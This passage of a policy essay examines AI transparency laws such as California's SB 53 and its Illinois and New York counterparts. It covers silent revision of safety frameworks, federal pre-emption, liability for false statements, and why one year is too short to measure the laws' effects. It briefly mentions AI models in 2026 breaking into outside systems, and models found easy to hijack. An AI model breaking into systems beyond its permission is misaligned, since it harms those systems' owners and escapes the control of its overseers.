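The duty does not seem to have reduced silent revision so far. On Zhu's strict measure, developers failed to identify about 67% of material changes in the five 2026 revisions that came with an account of the changes, compared with about 60% in the three earlier ones. The difference could be due to chance, and SB 53 may not cover all of the revised documents. But the law was already in force when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy without listing every change.

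Illinois has copied this duty. Its developers will have 30 days to publish a material modification and a justification, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators could improve both laws by requiring a copy with every edit marked. Developers could produce one with almost no effort using ordinary word-processing software, and they would not have to decide which changes were material before showing them. The justification would still be useful, because a marked copy doesn't explain why the changes were made.

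### The case for a mandate

Anthropic argues for a law on the grounds that developers might otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models become more powerful. Meta and several other companies disclosed less in 2025 than before, which supports this worry.

Under SB 53, a large developer now risks a fine if it drops its framework or skips its release reports. But it can still rewrite almost any promise in the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

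A mandate can also help developers that would publish anyway, because they no longer have to worry that a rival will gain time by skipping its report, if the rival is large enough for the law to cover. Support for mandated transparency extends beyond people who want heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

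Ziosi and colleagues make a different case for compulsory reporting, arguing that it gives governments evidence for later decisions while restricting developers very little. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The argument depends on officials having the staff and expertise to use what they receive. The IRS, for example, lacked the staff to audit Trump's returns fully.

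### Objections to a mandate

The objection about small firms is weak against SB 53, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a report and smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts. The objection is stronger against a collection of different state laws. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer warned Congress in 2025 that a "patchwork" of state rules would be confusing and costly. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 state AI bills and 150 that became law. But most of these have nothing to do with frontier models, and the three frontier laws share most of their definitions.

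States can copy bad ideas from each other as easily as good ones. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives the example of a California rule on labelling AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the rule before it took effect, but by then New York, Florida and Virginia had taken up the idea. Other states could also copy the gaps in SB 53, and New York has already copied its narrow definition of an incident.

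Box-ticking is a more serious risk. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a developer could write a vague paragraph on each. Illinois's auditors could then confirm that the developer had followed its framework. Outside certification of chemical companies may have failed for a similar reason. Audits would be more useful if auditors could also report that a promise was too vague to test.

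The law allows redactions because developers worry that detailed reports could help competitors or attackers. Outsiders worry that a developer will hide embarrassing results by calling them trade secrets. Developers must explain each redaction, which helps a little, and the attorney general could ask to see the original, which they must keep for five years. But someone would first have to suspect that the redaction was improper.

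Legislators may also write the wrong definition into law too early. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. A narrow definition can miss dangerous models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53's threshold would have missed DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could push other dangerous models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

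A weak mandate might also replace a stronger norm. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them, so a developer could now treat SB 53's minimum as all that anyone can expect of it. The law encourages but does not require developers to disclose more than that minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law is too weak to be a national standard, and quotes the conclusion of the expert report behind the law that "transparency alone is insufficient".

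### Federal pre-emption and voluntary review

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In late 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt those laws.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes writing the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A single rule would be simpler for developers and would protect people in all 50 states. But a later Congress could weaken it, and states could not restore the lost protections. Pre-emption without an equivalent federal duty would be worse, because it would make disclosure voluntary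 again.

The states have tried to make a federal standard easier to adopt without giving up their own laws. All three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. California allows this for incident reports if the federal standard is roughly as strict as the state's or stricter.

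Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a tougher law in September 2026. Mills reports that their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A developer that withheld a report for a month could owe $7.5 million, so delay would be more expensive than it is under SB 53.

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary review of advanced AI models. Such a review could cover what system cards cannot, because government experts can examine information that would be too dangerous to publish. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and the public has little way to tell whether a confidential review was thorough.

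### Punishing false statements without requiring disclosure

A government could leave disclosure voluntary but punish developers that lie. American consumer law already prohibits deceptive business practices, and a company that advertised a safety test it never ran could break that law. SB 53 more specifically bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks.

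This route avoids most of the objections above, because officials do not have to decide what a system card should contain and a company that publishes nothing has no paperwork. It would also support unravelling, which works only if audiences can rely on what companies disclose.

The weakness of liability for false statements is that a developer can still say nothing without penalty. A ban on releasing false tax returns would have changed nothing in 2016, because Trump didn't release any returns. Liability could even reduce disclosure, if lawyers advise a developer to say less. A developer that breaks a promise also hasn't necessarily lied, since it may have intended to keep the promise when making it.

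SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a statement like Anthropic's mistaken first explanation of its July incidents. The exemption is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to publish early findings or admit mistakes. But it also means the attorney general would have to show that a false statement was unreasonable or dishonest, which usually requires access to internal documents.

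The ban on lying is most useful alongside a duty to publish. With both, a developer risks a penalty for withholding bad results or lying about them, so the main way left to hide them is to be vague.

### Why one year is too short to measure an effect

A researcher who compared system cards from 2025 and 2026 could not tell how much of any improvement was due to SB 53. The major developers published frameworks before the law, and some may have improved them in late 2025 because they knew it was coming. Models also became much more capable in 2026, several of them broke into outside systems, and the EU began enforcing its rules. Any of these could have made developers publish more.

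Researchers also have no comparison group as good as the neighbouring cities in the study of Los Angeles restaurants. SB 53 covers nearly all the leading American developers, and they publish the same system card for customers everywhere, so people in Texas benefit as much as people in California. Researchers could compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, but there are too few of them for a reliable result.

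Outsiders would not see some effects of disclosure laws, even large ones. California keeps incident reports and assessments of internal models confidential. Outsiders also would not know if a developer fixed a dangerous flaw to avoid having to report it.

Better data should arrive soon. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general will start publishing combined figures on incidents and whistleblower reports in January 2027. Illinois's audits could eventually show whether developers follow frameworks that no outsider had checked before, and researchers could compare the audited promises with those from earlier years. Until then, the clearest measurable effects are on documents. OpenAI wrote a new framework to meet the law, which let a watchdog compare it with three system cards and find the missing tiers.
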